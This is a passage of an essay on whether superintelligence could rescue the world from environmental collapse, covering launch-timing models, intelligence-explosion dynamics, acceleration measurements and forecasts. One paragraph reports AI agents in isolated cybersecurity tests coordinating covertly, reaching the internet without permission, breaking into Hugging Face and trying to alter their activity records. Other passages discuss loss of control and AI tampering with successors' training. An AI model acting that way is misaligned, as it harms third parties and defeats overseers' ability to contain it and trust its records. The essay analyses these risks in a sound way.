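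Reading about sunlight reflection made no significant difference to donations or support for a carbon tax. Of the participants who read about it, 15.4% gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who read about racism. Their average support for a carbon tax was 3.71 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.80. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo could rule out a change of more than 0.21 points in either direction, which excludes a large effect, but a smaller one could still matter in a close vote.

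Earlier experiments on how learning about geoengineering affects support for climate policy had mixed results. In one American study, reading about geoengineering lowered support for emission cuts, and the size of the drop depended on how the text described it. In another, it raised support for a carbon tax. A British study found no effect on willingness to pay taxes. A German study found that people became more willing to pay for emission cuts, perhaps because the idea of spraying chemicals into the sky frightened them.

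Merk and Wagner ran the largest test, reported in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*. They showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for an American environmental group and counted how many liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Most comparisons of likes showed no clear difference, but among liberals, 2.06% signed up for the newsletter after an advertisement about cutting emissions, compared with 0.89–1.32% after advertisements about carbon removal or sunlight reflection. Sign-ups also fell among moderates, though one of the four differences was only marginally significant. They did not change significantly among conservatives.

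Merk and Wagner describe the newsletter result as crowding out. That reading is doubtful because sign-ups also fell when the advertisement told people to focus on cutting emissions and not be distracted by the new technology. The longer, less familiar message may have put people off.

The preprint *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change* finds that a broader belief, that innovation alone is enough, makes people less willing to give 1% of their household income to address climate change. This result comes from a statistical model of cause and effect, so it depends on whether the model accounts for the other differences between optimists and everyone else.

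On balance, a short and fair description of a remedy probably doesn't make the public much less willing to cut emissions. But mitigation deterrence could happen entirely among ministers, executives and modellers while public opinion stayed the same. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo mention a climate disaster game in which the players acting as citizens did not become complacent, but those acting as policymakers somewhat expected them to. A politician who expected this might weaken a climate policy before any voters had changed their minds.

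### Belief in AI as the remedy

The results for sunlight reflection may not carry over to AI. If sunlight reflection makes people more supportive of emissions cuts because it sounds dangerous, the prospect of a benign AI that invents clean energy might make them less supportive.

The closest experiment is by Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four read a short text about AI's environmental benefits or its energy use, attributed to either a scientist or a journalist, and the fifth read nothing. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing rated AI's likely effect on the environment at 8.5. The texts about benefits raised this by about 21 points and those about energy use lowered it by about 29, with little difference between the scientist and the journalist.

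Policy views moved less. The positive texts reduced support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 4.2 points, on a similar scale. The abstract reports this as a finding, but the combined result for the two positive texts was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069, even on a one-sided test). The negative texts raised support for regulation by 5.4 points, which was significant. Good news about AI raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15 points, a much clearer effect.

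The positive texts were about saving energy in buildings, yet they also made people more willing to pay for an AI chatbot. People may be treating everything called AI as one thing. If so, a smart thermostat could make an unrelated future superintelligence seem more credible.

But Brodeur and colleagues didn't ask whether people still wanted to cut emissions, so their experiment can't show whether hope in AI causes mitigation deterrence. Researchers could test this directly and fairly easily by telling one group that AI will probably repair the climate by 2040, telling another that this is very uncertain, and asking both whether they support a carbon tax.

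### Doing both

People who hope for a superintelligence can reply that AI research need not compete with emission cuts. AI researchers who quit would probably not take up work that cuts emissions, such as installing heat pumps. Stern and colleagues want to use AI to make the cuts happen faster. Hope can also motivate people to act, as well as give them an excuse not to. DeSmog's *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026), an article by researchers who surveyed attitudes to climate policy, suggests that optimism about technology can strengthen public demand for action if campaigners frame it well.

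The reply is right about most of the work, but the two do compete for some of the same electricity, grid connections and money. New Labor Forum's *Will the data center boom make the climate go bust* (2026) calls the data centre boom a "massive misdirection of capital" that could have paid for the transition. It also cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which only 5% of companies' AI pilot projects produced savings. Without the boom, though, many data centre investors would probably have bought something other than wind farms. The article is more convincing about gas plants. Utilities are building them for demand that may not appear, and a gas plant can run for decades even if the AI company it was meant for fails.

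Research and emission cuts also compete whenever a government or company counts a future technology towards a present target. This competition is easier to prevent, because a government can fund AI research generously and still set emission targets that no expected invention counts towards. McLaren and Markusson similarly ask climate modellers to show policymakers what would happen to each plan if its promised technology fell short. For a plan that relies on superintelligence, this would mean estimating how much warming would follow if the superintelligence arrived twenty years late, or arrived on time but was used for other work.

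## The case that superintelligence is the greater danger

Even a superintelligence that arrived in time to prevent collapse could do more harm than the collapse would have, if people lost control of it or a few people used it to rule everyone else. Many researchers who expect superintelligence therefore ask how much AI risk people should accept to escape other risks. They usually have nuclear war, pandemics or ageing in mind, but the same reasoning applies to environmental collapse.

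### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows the longer people stay in it. People take a step risk once, when they move to a new condition. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029. Its clearest example of a step risk is AI.

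Environmental collapse is roughly a state risk, because each further year of burning fossil fuels and wearing out soils brings another chance of collapse. Unlike the asteroid risk, though, the yearly risk isn't constant. It rises if people do nothing, because carbon dioxide builds up in the air, but they can lower it by cutting emissions.

Superintelligence is an imperfect example of a step risk too. A machine might behave well at first, but a new owner could turn it against the public ten years later. Launching it would then replace one state risk with another.

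### How long to wait

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) combines the two kinds of risk. In the model, people face a background risk every year until they launch a superintelligence. At launch they face the AI risk, which safety research reduces while they wait. If the launch succeeds, they are safe for good. Binder had human extinction in mind, but the equations apply equally well to collapse.

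Let *h* be the yearly risk of collapse, *p₀* the risk of an AI catastrophe if people launch today, and *s* the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The chance of surviving both dangers with a launch after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) (1 − *p₀* e^(−*st*))

The first factor is the chance of reaching the launch date without a collapse, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. The best moment to launch comes when the AI risk has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *s*), which happens after

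*t* = (1/*s*) ln(*p₀*(*h* + *s*)/*h*)

If this gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose launching now carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, so that *s* is about 0.105. If the yearly risk of collapse is 0.2%, the best wait is about 16 years, which lowers the AI risk to 1.9%. The overall chance of survival is then 95%, compared with 90% for launching today. If the yearly risk of collapse is 1%, the best wait is only 1.4 years, and it barely improves on launching today.

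All of these numbers are invented, and the answer changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Best wait at 0.2% yearly collapse risk | Best wait at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 years | 1.4 years |
| AI risk starts at 50% | 31 years | 17 years |
| Safety work cuts AI risk by 2% a year | 5 years | Launch now |
| Safety work cuts AI risk by 50% a year | 5 years | 3 years |
| Success removes only half the collapse risk | 22 years | 8 years |
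| Collapse is a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe | 38 years | 23 years |

The best length of delay before building superintelligence can be shorter if safety research progresses slowly, because waiting adds little safety, or if it progresses quickly, because the work is soon done.

The last two changes matter most for a rescue from environmental collapse. The example assumes that a successful superintelligence ends the danger completely, which is disputed. If it removes only half of the yearly risk, people gain less by hurrying. The waiting times are the same if it ends the danger of collapse but adds a new yearly risk half as large. If the new risk is as large as the old one, launching never helps.

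The example also treats a collapse and an AI catastrophe as equally bad, although people might rebuild after a collapse but not after extinction. Someone who thinks a collapse is a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe would wait 23 years even if the risk of collapse were 1% a year.

If the yearly risk stays constant, the time the remedy takes to work doesn't affect the best wait. If building it and waiting for the Earth to respond takes 30 years, people go through those 30 years whenever they launch. At a 1% yearly risk, this cuts their chance of survival by about a quarter, whichever date they choose. But if damage is building towards a known deadline, the remedy has to start early enough to finish before it, as in the timing condition.

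Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level, people should eventually launch even a very dangerous superintelligence, because otherwise something else is certain to destroy them in the end. This holds in the model because people have no other way to become safe. In reality, they can reduce the risk of collapse directly, for example by cutting emissions, which makes waiting more attractive and leaves more time for safety research. When the yearly collapse risk drops from 1% to 0.2%, the best wait lengthens from 1.4 to 16 years and the chance of survival rises from 90% to 95%.

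Whoever decides when to launch a superintelligent AI may also be in more danger from other threats than the world as a whole. In Binder's example, a government that fears a nuclear attack accepts a higher AI risk than is best for humanity. This can make safety research backfire. Suppose the government faces a 1% yearly danger, so its best choice is to launch the AI at any AI risk below 8.7%. The rest of the world faces a 0.2% yearly danger and would prefer to wait until the AI risk is 1.9%. A new safety technique that lowers the AI risk from 10% to 5% would lead the government to launch the AI, and everyone else would face a 5% risk much sooner than they should.

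### Desperate gambles

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) describes the same choice without giving a date. A technology could improve life enormously, but it could also destroy civilisation if it fails. People must either take that risk or "suffer through life without it". Baum compares this with playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and too ill to live long without expensive treatment might reasonably accept.

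He applies this to AGI, which he says might improve itself into a superintelligence. Suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity without it has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If those are the only two choices, launching AGI gives humanity a better chance of survival, 50% rather than 40%.

But they may not be the only choices, and considering only those two makes the gamble look much more necessary than it is. If the 60% risk is spread evenly over a century, it is a little over 0.9% a year. If safety work also cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, people who wait 17 years and then launch have a 78% chance of survival.

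Baum finds the same dilemma in sunlight reflection. If a war or pandemic stopped the injections of particles into the stratosphere, temperatures would rise rapidly while people were still dealing with the first disaster. Since the injections might have to continue for centuries, this is a state risk. Baum cites estimates that put the risk of nuclear war at 0.1% to 1% a year. At 0.5% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war over two centuries would be 63%. He thinks civilisation might survive the worst of ordinary warming but not such a sudden rebound, so it might be right to accept the warming.

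Baum advises staying out of desperate circumstances. If warming, poverty and the threat of war are under control, a dangerous AGI is less tempting, so cutting greenhouse gas emissions is also a way to reduce AI risk. Schmidt would rather bet on AI because he expects the world to miss its climate goals anyway, which is a mild case of this temptation. But AI companies also compete for customers and investors, and lower emissions wouldn't change that. Baum says the value of this approach depends on how people come to develop AGI.

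Baum's examples of technologies that avoid the dilemma include bicycles, advanced solar power and nuclear fusion, which could help the environment without a serious chance of ending civilisation. Solar panels reduce one catastrophic risk without adding another, so the case for building them is stronger than a comparison of costs suggests.

### Whether faster growth is safer

Slowing technological development can also be dangerous. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study the risk that human activity causes extinction or an equally permanent loss of welfare. They trace the case for slowing down to *The Limits to Growth* and argue that it is usually mistaken if the goal is long-term survival.

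In the basic model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology. A society passes through a dangerous stretch, perhaps with weapons it can't yet defend against, and might later reach a safer one. If it moves twice as fast, it spends half as long at each level and faces about half the risk there. If the dangerous stretch lasts 50 years at a yearly risk of 0.5%, the chance of catastrophe is 22%. Getting through it in 25 years lowers that to 12%. If the society never reaches a safe level, catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed.

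Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a reason to expect that the world will eventually become safer. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they are willing to spend more on protection. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls, as some kinds of pollution have done in countries that became rich. In one of their simulations, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival only slightly, from 65% to 65.7%.

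All of this concerns state risk. When the danger comes from developing new technology, they find that faster growth might raise or lower the total risk. Suppose the yearly risk is proportional to the speed of development raised to the power *ζ*. If *ζ* is 1, each new invention carries the same risk at any speed, so faster development doesn't change the total risk. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk and halves the time development takes, so the total risk doubles. Good policy can make faster growth safer than this, especially if one precaution, such as testing wastewater for new diseases, covers many experiments at once.

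An intelligence explosion looks like a case where *ζ* is above 1, because a company that trains its next AI system within weeks has less time to find out what is wrong with the last one. If so, the result supports slowing AI research, even though faster growth in general would be safer.

The basic argument also applies only if all technologies accelerate together, whereas an intelligence explosion would speed up some fields far more than others. The full model assumes that policymakers balance safety against consumption correctly, which governments have not obviously done with climate change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge both limits. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a newer version of their paper, still concludes in its abstract that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

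### Counting the people alive today

Bostrom (2026) now argues for moving fairly quickly to superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares launching one to risky surgery for a disease, mainly ageing, that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could find cures for most of what kills them.

He considers only the interests of people who already exist, who have about 40 years left to live on average. If a superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore lengthen the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is 42 years.

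Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk, and his later models allow people to wait for safety work. Their launch dates are still much earlier than Binder's, because the background danger in them is each person's own risk of dying, about 2.5% a year. If safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, his formula gives an immediate launch for an initial risk of 10% and a wait of about nine years for an initial risk of 50%.

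Almost all of the 97% comes from the hope of living for centuries, and very little from avoiding environmental collapse. Suppose a superintelligence prevented a collapse that would have killed everyone, but did nothing about ageing. On Bostrom's measure, a 0.2% yearly risk of collapse would then justify an AI risk of only about 7%, and a 1% yearly risk would justify about 29%. Someone who wants superintelligence only for a sustainable transition can't use the 97% figure to justify the risk.

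Bostrom's model also gives no weight to the people who might have lived later if humanity had not gone extinct, and this omission has a large effect. In a note introducing the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside for future work "which might never get done". Many people also care more about their grandchildren than about their own chance of living to 1,400. Bostrom replies that younger people care about their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects may roughly cancel. That may be true within families, but it doesn't account for people who have not been born.

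The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such support for faster AI development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom thinks older people should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence, since they have less time to wait, but Häggström, at 58, is more worried that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best policy is to pause for a few months or years once AGI exists but before companies deploy it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could then test the actual system and use its abilities to make it safer, so each month of delay would improve safety more than a month of delay would now.

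The advice to develop advanced AI quickly and then pause before using it makes sense if people can reliably stop there. A company that had just built such a valuable machine would be under great pressure to use it, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead. Rapid development might also leave too little time to agree on a pause.

### Whether machines would need a living planet

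For a rescue to succeed, a superintelligence would have to leave people alive and keep the climate and ecosystems in a state they can live with. Lovelock, best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable, expected it to maintain those conditions out of self-interest. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that intelligent machines, which he called cyborgs, would soon succeed humans as the leading form of intelligence.

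Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an article adapted from the book, gives the core of Lovelock's argument. Living things help to keep the Earth cool as the Sun heats it. The machines would have to live here too, so they would need "us and the whole organic world" to go on regulating the climate. He therefore expected no war between humans and machines.

A machine doesn't need nearly as cool a planet as a person does, and could easily operate in a climate that ruined most farms. This weakens the idea, even though it is appealing not to have to program the machines with good values. Baum notes that humans can no longer shed heat when the wet-bulb temperature, which combines heat and humidity, passes 35°C. Computer chips routinely run at 60–80°C, and manufacturers sell some that work at 125°C. Heat makes computing less efficient, but the theoretical minimum energy for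 erasing a bit of information is proportional to absolute temperature, so 5°C of warming would raise it by less than 2%.

Lovelock's argument is stronger for extreme heating, since machines would also struggle on a planet whose oceans had boiled away. But a superintelligence could prevent that heating by reflecting sunlight, which doesn't require forests, coral reefs or people. It could also move its computers into space. The threat from the Sun is remote anyway, because it brightens by only about 1% every hundred million years.

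For a while, machines would have a better reason to keep people alive, because they would need human workers to run mines, power stations and chip factories, and those workers would need food. This protection would end once robots could do the work. The hope of a rapid rescue relies on robots building more robots, so people would lose the protection just as the rescue became possible.

Lovelock attached a similar condition, writing that the machines would need the organic world "initially at least". He thought they might come to see humans as humans see plants, and that their scientists might keep collections of live people as botanists keep plants at Kew Gardens. He hoped that humans and the rest of organic life would have "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change, and he expected the new age to end nearly four billion years of biological life on Earth. That prospect made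 him proud as well as sad, but it isn't the sustainable transition most people want.

A superintelligence could also destroy the biosphere without being hostile to it. Baum describes an AGI programmed to excel at chess that kills everyone by converting the whole planet into a computer for finding better moves. The example is a caricature, and today's AI systems learn from human writing rather than from a single rule, but it shows that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine care about forests. A machine could know far more ecology than any human and use that knowledge only to predict where it could build.

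Molecular nanotechnology would make an indifferent superintelligence more dangerous. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) mentions, as a speculative possibility, that someone could misuse the technology to make tiny self-replicating machines that outcompete organic life and rapidly consume the Earth's resources. Self-replication would also let carbon-removal machines spread quickly enough to matter, so using them would require a very dependable way to stop them.

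If a superintelligence protects the biosphere, it will probably be because people managed to give it that goal, or because it obeys people who want the biosphere protected.

### Losing control, or keeping it in a few hands

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, examine how both of these could fail. The co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, so these warnings do not come only from people who want to stop AI. They consider an intelligence explosion a serious but very uncertain possibility, which is more cautious than the confident prediction that Hattiangadi and colleagues criticise.

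People could lose control of AI systems as they take over AI research, because human researchers would have fewer chances to notice problems and might lose the expertise to fix them. A system with the wrong goals could pass them on by tampering with its successors' training. Using other AI systems to supervise this research might help, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. The worst outcomes Chan and colleagues consider include human extinction.

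In a recent example they give, OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. This is good evidence that current systems can cooperate in ways their developers didn't intend, and that attempts to isolate them can fail. It doesn't show that the agents were pursuing power for its own sake, and they were far less capable than a superintelligence would be.

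A superintelligence could be dangerous even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. Courts, elections, rival companies and rival states can limit powerful people only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Chan and colleagues warn that one state might turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might attack first to prevent this. Governments also depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to cooperate, but automation could make their cooperation unnecessary.

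Such a group might still repair the climate, since its members would live on the same planet. But they could also protect themselves from much of the damage, perhaps by cooling the regions they cared about at the expense of rainfall elsewhere, or by building air-conditioned cities and leaving everyone else to cope. Preventing collapse for a few million people would be much cheaper than a sustainable transition for eight billion, and the people left out would have no way to make the group do more.

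Chan and colleagues also warn that AI might speed up threats more than remedies. A virus copies itself and spreads, but people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each patient. An environmental rescue would also be slow because it would take years of construction. The dangers of superintelligence could therefore arrive well before its environmental benefits.

They also see reasons for hope. AI might far exceed humans in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give society time to respond. It could also speed up safety research. If many groups soon had access to similar systems, no single group would dominate, but more people would also have access to dangerous abilities.

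### Proposals to slow down

People who accept these dangers disagree about how much to slow AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares propose the strictest limits. According to Bostrom, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, because they think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. He says they still seem to favour building one eventually, after a very long delay. If they are right about the risk, the world loses little by giving up hope of an AI rescue, but must prevent collapse by other means.

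Chan and colleagues propose a less drastic approach, in which governments would find out how far AI companies have automated their own research and then consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Governments could also develop ways to pause particular work in data centres and to check whether other countries are keeping an agreement. They accept that delay has a downside, since an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing by years or decades. They also warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow every company except one it favours.

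Bostrom puts more weight on the benefits lost to a pause and the ways it could go wrong. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Computer hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively once it ended. A temporary halt might become permanent, especially under a strict global agreement that left nowhere for the work to continue. The world would also remain exposed for longer to dangers that advanced AI could have reduced, including environmental ones.

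He thinks the leading developer could pause with fewer of these problems, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. It would also be short, because the leaders are so close together. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres were idle.

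Each year of delay in building a superintelligence would add at most about 0.02°C of warming, even if it would have stopped all emissions on the day it arrived. People emit about 42 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, including from clearing land, and each trillion tonnes warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. A two-year pause would add up to 0.04°C, and the 16-year wait in the example about 0.3°C. The second figure is large enough to matter, particularly if it carries the world past a tipping point. The actual extra warming would be lower because no superintelligence could replace the world's power stations and vehicles overnight, and cutting emissions during the delay would lower it further.

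## When an intelligence explosion might happen

In November 2026, several forecasters sharply cut their estimates of *A*, the number of years until superintelligence, because an outside group had measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of the new dates assume an intelligence explosion, so they are only as credible as the argument that AI research can accelerate itself.

### How AI research could feed itself

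Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems take over part of the work of AI research, which in effect gives a company more researchers. The larger workforce produces better AI systems, which then take over more of the work or do it faster. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use a better program almost immediately, while better chips take years to manufacture.

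The AI research workforce could become very large. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and AI systems use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than today's.

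More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easy ideas go first. Let *Q* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues assume that

*dQ*/*dt* = *Q*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

where *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* is proportional to *Q*, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. The growth rate of *Q* is then proportional to *Q*^(*λ*−*β*), so progress accelerates only if *λ* is larger than *β*.

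Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, *r* = *λ*/*β*, called the returns to research effort. Roughly, a workforce that grows by 1% produces software that is *r*% better. If *r* is above 1, the better software enlarges the workforce by more than 1%, and each round of the loop gains more than the last. If *r* is below 1, each round gains less and progress fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of about 5 for computer chips and about a third for the American economy. These figures are somewhat too high for this comparison because they count spending on equipment as well as labour.

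For AI software, Chan and colleagues rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r*, which are based on the history of three subfields. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.7–2.1, 0.4–2.7 and 1.1–3.2, so two of the three include values too low for an explosion.

Averaged over the subfields, *λ* is 1.40 and *β* is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. From that starting rate, progress would be ten times as fast about 17 months after full automation. The equation has the same form as von Foerster's population formula, and it gives an infinite value after about 19 months. The equation must fail before then, and the tenfold speed-up comes only two months earlier.

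The value of *λ* also looks suspicious. As Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. A *λ* of 1.4 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers, and perhaps it caused some of the increase in output. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the estimates of *r* too high. If *λ* were 1 and *r* stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which changes little. If *r* were 0.8, the speed-up would not happen.

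Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's main training. A few brilliant artificial researchers might also achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not.

### What could slow the loop

Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that test their ideas. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software wouldn't change this, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. If small experiments reliably predict what happens at full scale, the limit set by computing power mostly disappears. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody yet has the data to settle which is true.

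Training data could also run short. The amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have got round this by letting AI systems learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Much the same is possible in AI research. It is harder in biology and most environmental technology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

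Some research tasks may resist automation. In theory, automating the rest fast enough can still produce an explosion, but Chan and colleagues know of no data on which tasks would remain or how much they would slow research.

Training time could also slow an intelligence explosion. A large training run can last three months or more, whereas the ninth doubling in the 17-month calculation takes about two weeks. To keep that pace, a company would have to improve its software several times in the time a single training run now takes. It might do this by repeatedly upgrading an existing model, but it isn't clear how far that can go.

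Ord calls the time needed to go once round the loop the "generation time", and shows that if this delay stays fixed, growth never becomes infinite at a finite date, however large the gain in each round. Growth could still be faster than exponential. His result is a good reason to distrust the last few months of any model that ends in an infinity, but it doesn't rule out a tenfold speed-up. He also points out that many of these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in its intelligence, so they may understate what would happen.

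### How much faster research is already going

The best measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access and free use of their models.

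METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). On an index that combines many benchmarks, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

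METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. That share of the 0.9 gain over the baseline of 1 implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the clearer trend appears only when unreleased models are included.

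Doubling the overall pace of progress would require a much larger boost to research labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better algorithms. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so these must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by a factor of four to nine, the square of the algorithmic speed-up. Some of the easy ideas have already been found, so Cotra settles on a factor of roughly ten, with wide uncertainty.

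Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve, but this is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the company's earlier staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. When METR tried to measure the effect on programmers directly, it found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thinks that result was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

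In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, counting only the computing power used for experiments. If AI multiplied labour by ten, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If the company also bought ten times as much computing power, progress would be ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that having more productive researchers gives a company a strong incentive to buy that extra computing power, and that allowing for it cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

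This affects how long the acceleration can last. If each speed-up needs more computers, the loop can't run much faster than companies can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

### The forecasts

People disagree about dates partly because they are forecasting different things. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses two milestones. The first, a "superhuman AI researcher", is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, a "top-expert-dominating AI", is better than the best human experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's latest dates.

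The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he interviewed Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who expects slower progress. The latest large survey to ask AI researchers for dates appears to be from 2023, and AI Impacts gives the survey's definitions.

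| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best humans at AI research | Within a couple of years, possibly months |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
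| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Even chance by 2040 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Unaided AI does every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | For any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037, 50% by 2116 |

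The last two rows should be fairly close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The survey also predates all the systems METR measured.

All of these milestones concern *A*, and reaching them would not in itself repair the climate. A superhuman AI researcher might not be a superintelligence, since it need only excel at improving AI. Chan and colleagues warn that even AI systems that surpass humans in general may not speed up other technology much, for reasons similar to those Amodei lists. Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will have robots doing simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. The world could therefore have superhuman AI research and still build power stations at close to the present pace.

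The AI Futures Project's dates also depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, which is no longer a safe assumption. In a survey covered in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

### How the dates have moved

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project thought events were moving at 70–90% of the speed of its *AI 2027* scenario (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expects the fastest progress, thought there was an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Three months later, the group judged the acceleration to be five months ahead of the scenario. Patel, who earlier in the year would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, came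 to expect it in 2030 or sooner. The 2023 survey had already put the even-chance date for AI that does every task 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey did.

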